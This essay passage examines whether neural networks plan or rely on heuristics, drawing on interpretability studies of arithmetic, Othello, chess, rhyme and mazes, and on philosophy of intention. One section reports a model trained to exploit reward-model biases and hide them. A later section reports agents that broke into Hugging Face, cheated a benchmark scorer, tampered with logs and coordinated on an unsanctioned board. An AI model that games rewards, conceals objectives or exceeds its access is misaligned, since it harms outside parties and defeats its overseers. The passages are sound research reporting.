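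They then patched individual neurons and found that about 200 per layer, or 1.5%, were enough to produce the right answers. Many of these neurons respond to simple patterns in the numbers. One is active for subtractions whose result lies between 150 and 180, and it raises the scores of the numbers in that range. Others respond to even numbers, certain remainders or certain digits.

Rules like these can together pick out a single answer. Suppose that, for 226 − 68, one neuron raises the scores of all numbers from 150 to 180, a second raises those of numbers from 140 to 160, and a third raises those of numbers ending in 8. Only 158, the correct answer, gets a boost from all three.

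An automatic test matched 91% of the important neurons to at least one type of rule. It counted a match when a neuron's strongest activations overlapped by more than 60% with the problems the rule covers. Switching off every neuron of one type lowered accuracy on the problems that fit the type by an average of 29 points, from 95%. Accuracy on other problems fell by less. Switching off neurons from several of the rules that apply to a problem lowered accuracy far more than switching off the same number of neurons from rules that don't apply.

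The 96% measures how well the circuit reproduces the model and the 91% is a share of neurons, so neither is the share of answers that the named rules would get right on their own. Nikankin and colleagues also chose the types of rule by looking at activation patterns, so they may have imposed human categories on the model. But the knockouts show that the rules affect the problems they should. The model's errors also fit this account. More of the rule neurons applied on problems it got wrong than on problems it got right, but together they raised the right answer's score slightly less.

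Small networks can learn a single compact procedure instead. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) describes one for modular addition, which works like adding hours on a clock. The network turns each number into an angle and adds the angles using identities such as

cos(x + y) = cos x · cos y − sin x · sin y.

On a 12-hour clock, 9 is 270° and 5 is 150°. Their sum is 420°, which is the same position as 60°, or 2 o'clock.

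*Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (Kantamneni and Tegmark, 2025) proposes a similar procedure for ordinary addition in language models, including two that Nikankin and colleagues studied. The two accounts partly overlap. A neuron that is active for even numbers follows a heuristic in Nikankin and colleagues' account, while in Kantamneni and Tegmark's it responds to a component of the number's representation that repeats every two numbers. They disagree about whether such neurons belong to one organized calculation.

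### How Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59

Lindsey and colleagues found two parallel paths in Claude 3.5 Haiku's graph for "36+59=". One path estimates the sum. Features for adding something near 57 lead to a feature for adding a number near 36 to one near 60, which leads to a feature for sums near 92. The other path handles the last digit. A feature for adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9 leads to a feature for sums ending in 5. The model answers 95, the number ending in 5 that is closest to 92.

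The second path works like a lookup table, since the model has memorized the sums of single digits. Unlike the school method, neither path carries a 1.

The model still describes the school method when asked. The researchers also traced the answer "95" in that conversation and found the same features. They suggest that the model learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training text, and learned to add through a separate process. A model's statements about whether it planned could be wrong for the same reason.

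### Legal moves in Othello

In the board game Othello, a player must place each piece so that it traps a line of the opponent's pieces between itself and another of the player's pieces. The trapped pieces then change color. Othello-GPT is a transformer with eight layers and 25 million parameters that reads the moves of a game and predicts which moves are legal next. It never receives the board, but a probe can read the state of each square from its activations. Editing that state in the activations changes the predicted moves to match the edited board.

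*OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics*, an interim report that Adam Karvonen, Can Rager and two colleagues posted on the forum LessWrong in 2024, concluded that the network probably computes the board with many independent local rules, rather than with the compact model of the game it appears to have. One rule marks B4, C4 and D4 as the opponent's when a piece lands on A4 and both B4 and C4 are occupied. The rule is wrong if B4 or C4 belongs to the other side, and later layers correct the error.

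The network handles legal moves in a similar way. There are 1,036 patterns of pieces that can make a move legal, and neurons in three layers detect 75.2% of them almost perfectly. Each neuron usually has a small effect, and switching one off in layers 3 to 6 lowers the probability of its move by an average of 1.5 points. The network's top prediction is an illegal move about 0.01% of the time, whereas a short program for the rules would never choose one.

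Karvonen and colleagues call this conclusion their best guess and don't rule out a compact algorithm. Commenters on the post urged caution because the network's design may force it to use many parallel rules. The obvious way to work out the board is to replay the game move by move, which takes up to 60 steps, and the network has only eight layers.

Second, an algorithm that runs in parallel can look like a mass of unrelated checks when researchers examine one neuron at a time. If a short description could generate all the checks, the network might be running one algorithm. *Transformers Converge to Invariant Algorithmic Cores* (Schiffman, 2026) supports this concern. It found that networks trained on modular addition first learn a compact calculation and then, with further training, spread it redundantly over many equivalent parts.

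### Strong chess without outside search

In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) trained a transformer with 270 million parameters to predict the move evaluations of Stockfish 16, a chess engine that uses search. Stockfish spent 50 milliseconds estimating the chance of winning after each legal move in positions from 10 million human games, which produced 15.3 billion examples. To play, the software runs the network once for each legal move and picks the move with the highest predicted value.

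The network reached a rating of 2895 in fast games against humans on Lichess, which is grandmaster level, but 2299 against other programs. It solved 95.4% of 10,000 puzzles, compared with 95.6% for AlphaZero with search. Only 1.33% of the puzzle positions were in its training data.

Both sides can cite this result as support. Ruoss and colleagues argue that the network does too well on new positions to be relying on memorization, and that it has learned an approximate version of Stockfish's search-based evaluation. When they compared networks with the same number of parameters, puzzle accuracy rose from 54.7% with two layers to 81.3% with 16, then levelled off. More layers would help a network that carries out successive steps of a search, but they would also help one that builds complicated rules out of simple ones.

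However, the system picks moves by their predicted values, as a model-free learner does. Ruoss and colleagues say that it can't explicitly plan ahead and depends on good value estimates. In winning positions it sometimes switches between different ways to win, and may end up drawing. This happens partly because the training data gave every forced checkmate a value of 100%, however many moves it took.

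The result can't settle the dispute because the network, like Leela, learned from the results of searches, and it could reproduce those results with either look-ahead or heuristics. Ruoss and colleagues tested the network's play but, unlike Jenner and colleagues with Leela, didn't examine its internal mechanism.

### The case for heuristics as the default

The strongest argument that apparent planning is a collection of heuristics is based on how networks learn. Training rewards correct predictions, however the network makes them, so a heuristic that is often right helps immediately. Nikankin and colleagues examined Pythia-6.9B at several points in its training and found that heuristics already produced its arithmetic answers at the earliest point where it calculated well. Later training added more heuristics and did not replace them with an exact procedure. If that happens in arithmetic,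 where an exact procedure is short and useful, it seems even more likely in verse or chess.

Heuristics can also generalize. *The Heuristics Hypothesis*, an online essay, proposes that networks handle new cases by combining learned rules in ways that didn't occur in training. If so, a network wouldn't need look-ahead to play well on an unfamiliar board, though the essay adds that this doesn't rule out some form of search.

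The same description fits the best-known evidence of planning. In the carrot couplet, one rule could lead from the sound of "grab it" to "rabbit", another from "rabbit" to a comparison, and a third from the end of the line to the word itself. Each would be as narrow as the rule for 6 and 9. Leela might likewise have learned that a certain sacrifice usually goes with a certain later move. On this view, researchers call a chain of associations "planning" when its middle link is a future word or move.

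### Where the two accounts predict different results

The argument shows that a mechanism can be made up of narrow rules, but such a mechanism may still represent an outcome. A stored heuristic has no target that a researcher could swap, yet injecting "green" while Haiku wrote couplets often changed the words before the ending, and editing the Sokoban network's plan usually sent it along a new route. Rules that respond only to the present situation would not explain either result, because the text and the board had not changed.

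Researchers can try similar tests on behaviour alone. Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár (2025), in *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers*, trained a network as large as Ruoss and colleagues' largest to predict Stockfish's best move. They entered it in tournaments against five weakened versions of Stockfish, or of a related engine for the chess variant Horde, and let it play on Lichess.

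| Game | What differs from ordinary chess | Place among six players | Lichess rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Nothing | 3rd | 1550 |
| Chess960 | The pieces start in a shuffled order | 5th | 1571 |
| Horde | White has 36 pawns and no king, and Black wins by capturing them all | 6th | 1178 |

The network made legal moves more than 95% of the time in every game, so it had learned rules of movement that carry over to strange positions. Its strategy carried over less well. In Chess960, which keeps the goal but removes familiar openings, the network fell from third place to fifth. Its rating on Lichess didn't drop, and Mészáros and colleagues suggest that this is because human opponents rely on memorized openings too. Reliance on familiar patterns would explain the fall, but a network that looks ahead could also do worse, because it needs learned judgments about the positions it reaches,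 and those could be less accurate on unfamiliar boards.

Horde is a weaker test than it seems because the network's input includes only the position, not the new goal. A network that planned perfectly for checkmate would also play badly. To test whether the moves depend on a represented goal, researchers would have to train a network that receives its goal as an input, and then change that goal.

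Heuristics and computed solutions can also coexist in one network, as in Leela's forgotten puzzles and Haiku's answer to the Dallas question. *Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity* (2025) studies a simplified one-layer transformer that decides whether points in a graph are linked by a path. One part of its weights implements an algorithm and the other a heuristic. When the researchers trained only on graphs whose longest distances the transformer could cover, the heuristic part stopped growing and the algorithm dominated.

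Evidence that a network uses heuristics on one task is therefore weak evidence that it uses them on another task, or even on another problem of the same kind. When researchers have seen only a network's successes, it is reasonable to assume by default that it uses heuristics. That assumption becomes much less reasonable for a particular behaviour once researchers find that changing a target the network represents also changes the steps that lead to that target.

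### Whether reusable rules can add up to planning

Some rules compute one narrow thing but apply in many contexts. Lindsey and colleagues found the feature for 6 and 9 active in many texts that aren't sums. In a table of astronomical measurements, earlier periods had lasted 38 or 39 minutes, so the model predicted that one starting at minute 6 would end at minute 45. In a list of scientific papers, the feature helped to predict the publication year of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The journal's first volume came out in 1960, so the year is 1959 + 36 = 1995. When the researchers replaced the feature with one for 9 and 9, the prediction became 1998.

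The model can also use a sum without writing it. In "(4 + 5) * 3", features for 4 + 5 push the model toward writing "9", but other features respond to the rest of the expression and help it use 9 as an intermediate result, and the model writes "27".

Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026), in *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, found similar reuse in three Llama models. Many of the same neurons matter whether a problem appears in symbols, in words or as Python code. When a model solved a problem in one format but failed in another, copying these neurons' activations from the successful run corrected more than 97% of failures in addition and subtraction. Copying activations from the same number of random neurons corrected almost none. But the successful run had already solved the same problem, so the copied activations may have supplied the answer as well as restored the calculation.

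A network can solve problems it has never seen by reusing flexible rules, so success on such problems is weaker evidence of planning. But these rules don't amount to a plan. The feature for 6 and 9 computes a digit from numbers that are already available, and the 9 in "(4 + 5) * 3" is an intermediate step that doesn't depend on the final answer. A million such rules would improve the network's arithmetic without representing a future outcome that guides the present step.

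Narrow rules can produce planning when some of them take an outcome as their input. The Sokoban network's kernels are local rules, but some extend a route back from a target. The features in Haiku that produced 0.8 from a suggested answer of 4 resemble the lookup for 6 and 9, but one of their inputs was the answer the model was working towards.

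## When an internal state counts as a goal

In the cosine problem, the user supplied the answer that Claude 3.5 Haiku worked towards, but nobody supplied "rabbit" in the couplet. Training had taught the model mainly to predict the next token, so the "rabbit" features at the line break could be a forecast that the line will end in "rabbit", or a target that the model writes the line to reach. Either way, the state shapes the words before the ending, so it counts as planning, but it would be a goal only if it is a target.

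### Forecasts and aims

It may seem that a mere forecast couldn't shape the middle of a line, but it could. Suppose the model has read the text c and represents a probability for each possible last word w. It can then predict the next token x with

P(x | c) = Σ P(w | c) · P(x | c, w),

where the sum runs over the possible last words. Lines that end in "rabbit" often contain a comparison, so a high probability for "rabbit" raises the probability of "like". The model doesn't need to favour rabbits for this to happen. If a researcher replaces the forecast with "green", the earlier words will change to suit "green". A forecaster therefore passes the test of swapping the target, and meets the condition for backward planning as well.

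Lindsey and colleagues argue that the model isn't simply predicting its own output, because several candidate words are active and pushing it towards one of them changes what it writes. But a prediction spread over several endings would also have several candidates active, and changing that prediction would also change the text, since the model produces text from its own predictions.

The two readings imply different behavior when the text departs from what the state represents. Suppose the model expects a line to end in "rabbit" with probability 0.8 and "habit" with probability 0.2, and a researcher forces the word "powerful" into the line. Suppose also that "powerful" has a probability of 0.01 in lines that end in "rabbit" and 0.1 in lines that end in "habit". Multiplying the probabilities for each ending gives 0.008 and 0.02, so a forecaster should now give "rabbit" 29% and "habit" 71%.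 A system that was aiming at "rabbit" would instead keep that ending and choose the coming words to reach it, and might write "a powerful rabbit".

Philosophers call this difference direction of fit, and usually explain it with an example from Elizabeth Anscombe's *Intention* (1957). A man goes shopping with a list, and a detective follows him and writes down everything he buys. If both lists include "butter" but the man bought margarine, the shopper's mistake is in what he bought, and he can't fix it by changing his list, whereas the detective's mistake is in his record.

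The same computation in a language model may resemble a prediction at one time and a goal at another. Suppose the model is training on an existing poem and expects "rabbit" where the poet wrote "habit". The prediction was wrong, and training adjusts the weights to improve it. When the model writes its own couplet, there is no existing line to match, and the prediction helps to produce the ending. The network need not change between the two cases. Researchers could look for a difference by forcing the same unexpected word into a line the model is reading and into one it is writing, then checking whether the "rabbit" features fade equally fast.

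### States that describe and direct

Some states may both describe the world and direct action. Millikan (1995) calls them pushmi-pullyu representations, after the Doctor Dolittle animal with a head at each end. A standard example is the honeybee's dance, which indicates where nectar is and also sends other bees there. Millikan considers such a state more primitive than a description joined to an instruction, because separate descriptions and instructions require a system that can combine facts with goals. Millikan thinks human intentions are probably pushmi-pullyu representations too.

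Other philosophers have argued that an intention is partly a prediction. Gilbert Harman held in "Practical Reasoning" (1976) that someone who intends to do something also believes that they will do it. J. David Velleman went further in *Practical Reflection* (1989), arguing that an intention is a self-fulfilling expectation that a person holds because they want it to come true. Donald Davidson argued that a person can intend to do something without believing that they will. In his example, a man who presses hard on his pen to make ten carbon copies may intend to make ten while doubting that the pressure reaches the tenth. Someone who thinks intention requires belief can answer that the man intends only to try.

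If Harman or Velleman is right, showing that the "rabbit" state is a forecast wouldn't show that it isn't an intention. But a forecast that brings about its own truth isn't enough either. A rumour that a bank will fail can make the bank fail, even if nobody wanted that. Velleman's account excludes the rumour because it requires the wish, and none of the rhyme experiments tested for anything like a wish. (Whether a whole model can intend something is a further matter.)

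### What a state needs in order to represent

A state that represents a goal must meet the general conditions for representation. In *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, Harding gives three criteria for saying that a pattern of activations represents a property. The pattern must carry information about the property, the system must use that information to perform its task, and the pattern must be able to misrepresent the property. Harding draws on Nicholas Shea, who argues in *Representation in Cognitive Science* (2018) that what a state represents depends on its role in explaining how a system does something that learning or selection has stabilised.

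Harding's example of possible misrepresentation involves a language model that judges whether sentences are grammatical. If the model wrongly rejects "John danced waltzes across the room", a researcher might suggest that it mistook "waltzes" for a verb. That explanation makes sense only if some internal state represents parts of speech and misrepresents "waltzes".

Information alone can't explain how an internal state can be wrong. *Use and usability* (2026) gives the example of a person wearing prisms that shift what they see, who reaches too far left for an object. Their internal state depends on what they are looking at as reliably as anyone's does, so it carries as much information. It is mistaken only in relation to what it is for, which here is guiding the hand. Similarly, the number that a probe reads from a language model's activations may carry information about a later word, but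 it can't be wrong about that word unless something depends on the number.

Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, gives a related list of requirements that leaves out misrepresentation. The state must carry information that the system can exploit, exploiting it must enable behaviour that holds up under small changes in conditions, and the state must help cause that behaviour. A map of Toronto carries information about the streets and about the ink its printer had in stock. Someone navigating by the map uses only the information about the streets, so for that person the map represents the streets and not the ink.

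Yetman limits this account to states that are supposed to fit the world. Ward (2026) complains that philosophers have mostly studied such states, although neuroscientists routinely attribute other kinds of content, such as motor commands. The conditions for representing a goal must therefore also cover how the state directs behaviour.

### Three conditions for a goal

One condition for an internal state to count as a goal is that the system's next step depends on both the outcome the state represents and which steps lead to that outcome. If the outcome stays the same but a different step now leads to it, the system should take that step.

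To count as a goal, the state must also stay the same when the route changes. A state that represents getting to the cheese produces a left turn in one maze and a right turn in another, whereas an internal command to turn left directs behaviour but is tied to one action. Yetman borrows an example from Shea in which a squirrel reaches a bird feeder under many different conditions. An explanation in terms of its muscles would differ each time, but a representation of the feeder as the goal, along with representations of the surroundings, explains all the routes.

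Finally, the state must be able to persist even if the outcome doesn't happen, with the failure lying in the steps taken toward it. This condition separates a goal from a forecast, since a forecaster should drop a forecast on learning that the outcome won't happen. A system may also drop a goal if it has no way left to reach it, so a fair test has to make the outcome less likely without making it impossible.

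The rhyme features meet some of these conditions. They carry information about the ending that the model uses. Changing the target word also changes the earlier words, which is some evidence that the state selects means. Nobody has published the forced-word experiment on Claude 3.5 Haiku, so there is little evidence for survival of a change of route or for frustration.

Like the "green" feature in Haiku, the planning features that Hanna and Ameisen found in Qwen-3 seem to represent a word in any context. The "accountant" feature looks the same whether the model is about to write the word or has just read it. This probably doesn't count against calling the state a goal, since "butter" is also the same word on the shopper's list and in the detective's record. The list and the record differ in who reads them and what the reader does with them. In Haiku, later processing seems to use the word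 represented at the line break as an ending. Researchers looking for a goal in a language model may therefore need to find the mechanism that uses the word this way, because no feature of the word alone will mark it as a target.

### A maze network with a movable target

In an early attempt to find a goal inside a trained network, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023, *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*) studied a network of 3.5 million parameters trained to reach a piece of cheese in a maze. During training, the cheese was always in the 5 by 5 block of squares at the top right. When the cheese is elsewhere, the network sometimes goes to the cheese and sometimes to the top-right corner. Researchers use the term goal misgeneralization for cases like this, where a system competently pursues a goal its developers didn't intend.

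Distances within the maze partly predict the network's choice. Mini and colleagues took about 5,000 mazes that had a square where the routes to the cheese and the corner split. Three distances, measured between the cheese, the corner and that square, predicted with 82.4% accuracy whether the network would reach the cheese, compared with 71.4% for always guessing that it would. The network was more likely to reach cheese that was closer in a straight line, even after the researchers accounted for the number of steps.

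About halfway through the network there are 128 channels, each a 16 by 16 grid of activations. The researchers inspected them and found 11 that track the cheese. They then replaced these 11 channels' activations with those from another maze. The network's most likely move where the routes split changed in 40% of 200 mazes when the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, and in 11% when it was in the same place. The channels therefore mainly carry the cheese's position, along with a little other information.

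Mini and colleagues then set a single activation, out of 32,768, to a high value. The network often headed for the corresponding part of the maze instead of the real cheese. This didn't work for every square, and it was harder for squares far from the path to the top-right corner. To measure control, they averaged the probabilities of the moves along the direct path to each square, using a geometric mean so that long paths don't score lower just for being long. In 13 by 13 mazes, the average was 0.647 when they edited one channel and 0.695 when they edited all 11. Moving the actual cheese worked better still, so other parts of the network must also track it.

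The researchers call these channels goal representations. This has some support, since the same channels guide different moves in different mazes, which fits the conditions about means and routes. But the channels represent where the cheese is. Editing them resembles giving a shopper the wrong address, which changes where the shopper goes but not what they want to buy. The edit moved the target by changing the represented location of the cheese, and the experiment didn't find a separate state that makes cheese worth reaching.

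Millikan's category fits this network better than a belief combined with a desire does. One state seems both to indicate where the cheese is and to draw the network there, more or less strongly depending on how near the cheese looks. The corner is even harder to classify. Mini and colleagues found circuits only for the cheese, so the network might represent the corner as a destination, or it might just tend to move up and to the right.

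### A language model with a hidden objective

Samuel Marks and colleagues (2025) deliberately gave a language model an objective, and Lindsey and colleagues traced how it worked. The objective was to exploit biases in reward models, the networks that score a language model's answers during training. The model's training text included invented documents about a fictional Oxford study that listed such biases. Marks and colleagues then trained the model to exploit some of the listed biases and left others out of this training. They also penalised it for mentioning the biases, so it learned not to disclose them when asked.

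The model's behaviour already suggested a general objective. As training on some biases went on, the model increasingly exploited the held-back ones too, along with new ones that the researchers described only in the prompt. Separate habits wouldn't explain this, since no one had rewarded those behaviours. The new biases are particularly informative because exploiting them was a new means to the same end.

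For the internal analysis, Lindsey and colleagues trained a transcoder with 10 million features. One feature was active almost only in passages about the fictional study or its biases. It was also active in all 100 short requests that they formatted as a conversation between a human and an assistant, whatever the topic. Without that format, it was active in only one of the requests, which asked for a poem and so touched on one of the biases. Five related features behaved similarly, although two were active in only 19% and 68% of the conversations.

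The researchers then suppressed these features and compared the model's responses.

| Response | Trained directly? | Normal | Features suppressed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adds a rhyme about the poem it has just written | No | About 48% | About 12% |
| Advises calling the emergency services, after a question on law schools | No | 42% | 6% |
| Urges the user to vote, after the same question | Yes | 56% | 0% |
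| Names the best ingredient for soup | Yes | "Chocolate" | "Vegetables" |

Beyond the behavioural evidence, these results show that one group of features contributes to several unrelated quirks, as we would expect if the quirks shared an objective. They also separate the objective from habit, which is hard to do from behaviour alone because adding chocolate to a soup and adding a rhyme to a poem look like products of the same objective. In the soup example, the path through the bias features was weak, and most of the push towards "chocolate" came from features for herbs and other recipe ingredients that had nothing to do with reward models. The model had apparently learned a direct link from recipes to chocolate alongside the general route.

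It is less clear that the features represent a goal. A model could have an accurate feature for "reward models have these biases" without caring about rewards. The feature becomes part of a goal because the rest of the network uses it to choose what to add to an answer. The features' constant activity in conversations could reflect either a standing objective or a learned association between the assistant's role and the documents about reward models. The suppression results are better evidence because they show that the model's choices depend on the features.

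The researchers also knew what they were looking for, and their transcoder's training data included the documents that described the objective. Lindsey and colleagues caution that their current methods would quite possibly miss a computation that matters for safety. The case shows that internal evidence can clarify how a known objective works, which is easier than discovering an unknown one.

### Measuring goals from behaviour

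Behaviour may be enough to identify a goal when internal evidence is hard to get. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) discuss two behavioural measures in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*. One, from MacDermott and colleagues (2024), tests how well a proposed utility function, which assigns a value to each outcome, predicts what a system does. This approach follows the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who argued that attributing a goal is justified by the predictions it yields.

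A simple version of such a measure shows the idea. Let a system choose between two passages, of which the left leads to cheese. Give cheese the value 1 and the empty passage 0, and assume that the system picks each action with a probability proportional to exp(β × value), where β measures how strongly value drives its choice. If the system goes left 90% of the time, the best fit is β ≈ 2.2. The score is how much better this predicts the choices than a coin toss does:

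0.9 × log₂(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × log₂(0.1/0.5) ≈ 0.53 bits.

A system that chooses at random scores 0. If the cheese is always on the left, a system that always goes left scores 1 bit, whether it is seeking the cheese or has a fixed habit of turning left. Moving the cheese distinguishes these cases. If the cheese is on the right half the time, a system that still always turns left scores 0, because the cheese's position no longer predicts its choices.

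Everitt and colleagues (2025) distinguish not pursuing a goal from being unable to reach it. They measure goal-directedness relative to the abilities that a task requires. If a model does badly on a task that tests of the separate skills suggest it could do well, it isn't fully using its abilities. According to Arghal and colleagues, this measure differs from plain performance and carries over between tasks.

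Both measures share the limits of behavioural evidence. Arghal and colleagues cite work showing that an observer's inferences about a goal are strictly limited when the system's internal model of the world differs from the real one, and other work on the problems that vague goals and uncertainty cause. A model with unintended goals could also behave well because good behaviour serves those goals. However, Arghal and colleagues also cite a result showing that an observer who can design the environments can in principle identify an agent's goal. This result assumes, among other things, that the agent sees everything, acts optimally and generalizes perfectly, and language models don't meet these assumptions.

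### An agent's target and its picture of the world

Arghal and colleagues therefore combined behavioural tests with probes. They had GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, move through small text-based grids to a goal square, one move at a time. The model could see the whole grid. It chose an optimal move less often as the grids got larger and had more walls, but rotating or reflecting a grid did not significantly change how often it did so.

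They then trained probes to reconstruct the grid from the model's activations at the end of the prompt. A small neural network identified the contents of about 70% of squares. On 11 by 11 grids it identified 75.7%, compared with 39.1% for a linear probe. The best guess for the goal's location was on average less than two squares off, even on the largest grids, but the probe usually marked several neighbouring squares as the goal too.

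This allows a fairer test of whether the model pursues its target, since a person with a bad map may walk to the wrong street while still pursuing their goal. On average, 57.9% of the moves that were wrong on the real grid were right on the grid that the probe decoded. Arghal and colleagues conclude that many failures come from an imprecise internal picture of the grid. The figure needs a baseline, though, because an arbitrary move has a good chance of being right on any map. When the goal lies diagonally across an open grid, two of the four possible moves are often optimal. The model's moves also fitted the real grid better than the decoded one, which means that the probe recovers only part of the model's information about the grid.

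The probes could also decode some of the upcoming route. Before the model wrote out any reasoning, a decoder predicted its first move 41.5% of the time and its first five moves exactly 7.3% of the time (random guessing would get about 0.1%). After the reasoning, accuracy on the first move rose to 66.5%, but routes of five moves or more became harder to decode. Writing out the reasoning seems to shift the information in the model's activations from the layout towards the next action.

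The interventions do little to locate a goal in the model. Replacing activations changed the model's moves only when the researchers replaced them in every layer at once, either at the tokens that make up the grid or at the last token before the answer. Replacing all the activations at the grid tokens is close to giving the model a different grid, and replacing all of them at the last token is close to copying the answer from another run, so neither shows where the model represents its target.

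A probe could also find the goal's location without showing that the model represents it as the goal. The prompt contains a symbol for the goal square, and a probe could detect that symbol just as it detects a wall. To test whether the model represents a location as its goal, researchers could keep the grid the same, change only the instruction so that the model has to walk to another object, and look for an internal state that changes with the instruction.

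An experiment with a key supports the same conclusion. When a locked door blocked the path, the model fetched the key and reached the goal every time. When Arghal and colleagues removed the door and left the useless key, the model picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its mistaken moves were towards the key. In grids with two equally short routes and a useless key on one of them, the model collected the key in 67.3% of runs and reached the goal slightly less often than in the same grids without a key (71.4% against 75.5%). Arghal and colleagues suspect that the model has learned to associate keys with progress in games. If so, this association competes with the target in the prompt, and some steps that look like means to an end are habits.

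### A devaluation test for a language model

Animal psychologists would test whether the key is a goal by making it worthless and checking whether the attraction to it fades. What would this test, called outcome devaluation, look like in a language model?

Researchers could train a model to use two software tools, one that returns weather reports and one that returns share prices, and reward it equally for using either. They would then lower the value of weather reports in a separate setting without the tools, for example by penalising the model whenever it chooses a weather report over something else. Finally, they would offer both tools again but hide the results, so that the model can't learn from them. If the model chooses a tool based on a representation of its outcome, it should use the weather tool less and the share-price tool as much as before. If it used both less, that would suggest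 the training had only made it reluctant to use tools.

Experimenters would also have to swap what the tools return, because a successor representation could pass a test that changed only the rewards. *Predictive representations* (2024) makes this point about the early animal studies.

If the prompt announced that weather reports are now worthless, the model might reason about the announcement in its text or follow it as an instruction, and neither would show what its earlier training had instilled. Changing the value by training avoids this problem, but it is much harder than announcing the change and may affect behaviour nobody meant to change.

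Nobody seems to have published a full test of this kind on a language model. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) comes close. It gave seven models pairs of prompts for the same task, such as writing an essay or translating from Chinese. The prompts in each pair differed only in what success would bring, such as how many lives it would save in a particular country. Judges who couldn't see these consequences then compared the two pieces of work. The paper's subtitle calls the finding a "utility-behavior gap", so models evidently don't reliably do better work for the outcomes they prefer.

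That result doesn't show that the models lack goals. They may already be doing their best on both prompts, or they may not treat an invented consequence as real, much as a rat that hasn't tasted the spoiled food may keep pressing the lever. The design also measures effort on one fixed task, while a devaluation test checks whether the system stops choosing an action whose outcome has lost its value.

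*Do bots feel bad?* (2026) proposes another related test, in which a model moves through a maze with squares of gold and mould. After each move, the experimenter would steer the model's activations along a direction that may register how well things are going, pushing strongly in the positive direction for gold and the negative direction for mould. The model would get no verbal feedback. If the direction works as a reward signal, the model should seek gold once the steering stops. If the experimenter then reverses the pushes, it should seek mould. But a learner with only stored values would also pass, because it experiences the new pushes on the same moves that the test measures. For a devaluation test, the experimenter would have to change the value of gold outside the maze, then return the model to the maze.

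The model with the hidden objective may be the best one to test, because Lindsey and colleagues have already separated a general route from a direct one. Researchers could train it on new documents reporting that reward models no longer like added rhymes in poems or chocolate in recipes, without showing it any new answers. If a representation of what reward models like guides its behaviour, it should add rhymes less often, because it was never directly trained to add them. It should mostly keep adding chocolate, which it was directly trained to do, much as an overtrained rat keeps pressing a lever.

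## Plans and goals reported in the newest AI systems

In 2026, developers and evaluators described commercial models as having plans and motives, and as knowing that they were doing something wrong, although nobody seems to have run a devaluation test on such a model. The evidence for these descriptions came from the models' text, actions, or activations. A plan in the text is the easiest to find, but it is weak evidence of how the model chose its steps, since the text can leave out what determined them.

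### The motive for the Hugging Face attack

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing AI agents (models that use software tools over many steps) on ExploitGym, a cybersecurity benchmark, when the agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models and datasets. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, investigated the break-in with Redwood Research, an AI safety group. METR judged that the agents' main motive seemed to be to understand how the benchmark's scorer worked, not to steal the answers.

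The investigators inferred this from what the agents did and wrote. According to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*, they spent six unpaid days at OpenAI. About 1,200 agents that should have been isolated had exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unsanctioned message board, and 700 of them took part in the attack.

According to the news site The Decoder, OpenAI had instead reported that the agents broke in to steal solutions to the benchmark. The order of events fits METR's account better. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that the agents had a universal cheat for ExploitGym within four hours. They then spent days trying to make the scorer accept cheats, and even tried to tamper with logs. Agents that could already cheat on every task presumably had little use for the solutions,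 but they still had to get past the scorer.

This evidence has two weaknesses. First, 7% of the transcripts the investigators examined were spoofed, so parts of the record are unreliable. Second, the motive describes a pattern across hundreds of agents that were reading one another's messages, so an agent could have followed a plan it found on the board without representing a goal of its own about the scorer.

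Alternatively, reinforcement learning may have taught the models to probe whatever scores them, a stored heuristic that would produce much the same attack. Researchers could separate these explanations by rerunning the benchmark in a sealed copy and varying what the agents are given at the start. If the agents received the scorer's code, those that sought to understand it should stop trying to break in, while those that sought the solutions should continue. If they also received the solutions, only agents with a habit of probing should continue. METR has asked AI companies to investigate the "motives" behind serious incidents and how training and deployment produced them, and experiments like this would be one way to do it.

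### A planned rhyme in Claude Sonnet 4.5

In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) looked for plans in activations. They introduced the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, and applied it mainly to Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released in September 2025.

The J-lens corrects a weakness of the logit lens, which assumes that earlier layers encode information in the same way as the last one. For each layer ℓ, the researchers measure how a small change to the activation h at position t would change the model's final state at t and at every later position t′. They then average over positions and 1,000 passages of text:

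J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t, for t′ ≥ t.

Multiplying an activation by J_ℓ and then applying the model's final step gives a ranking of words. The top words are those that the activation would make the model more likely to say, now or later, in an average context. Each word also has its own direction in each layer, so researchers can swap one word for another. For example, if an activation contains 6 units of the "fight" direction and 1 unit of the "light" direction, the swap subtracts 5 units of "fight", adds 5 units of "light", and leaves the rest of the activation unchanged.

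Gurnee and colleagues gave the model the line "The soldier marched into the night," and it continued, "Prepared to face the coming fight." At the start of the second line, the J-lens already showed "fight". When they swapped "fight" for "light", the model wrote "morning light" instead of "coming fight". This is very probably a causal test of planning on a larger model than Claude 3.5 Haiku. Anthropic doesn't publish model sizes, but Sonnet models are larger than Haiku models of the same generation.

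The word before the rhyme changed to suit the new target, which a learned association between the first line and its rhyme wouldn't explain. But "morning light" is a common phrase, so the model might have retrieved it as a unit, and the same worry applies to "an accountant". The researchers also made the swap at every position in the text, so the result doesn't show that the state at the line break caused the change. That matters because in several open models the rhyme can be read from the state at the line break, but the model doesn't use it.

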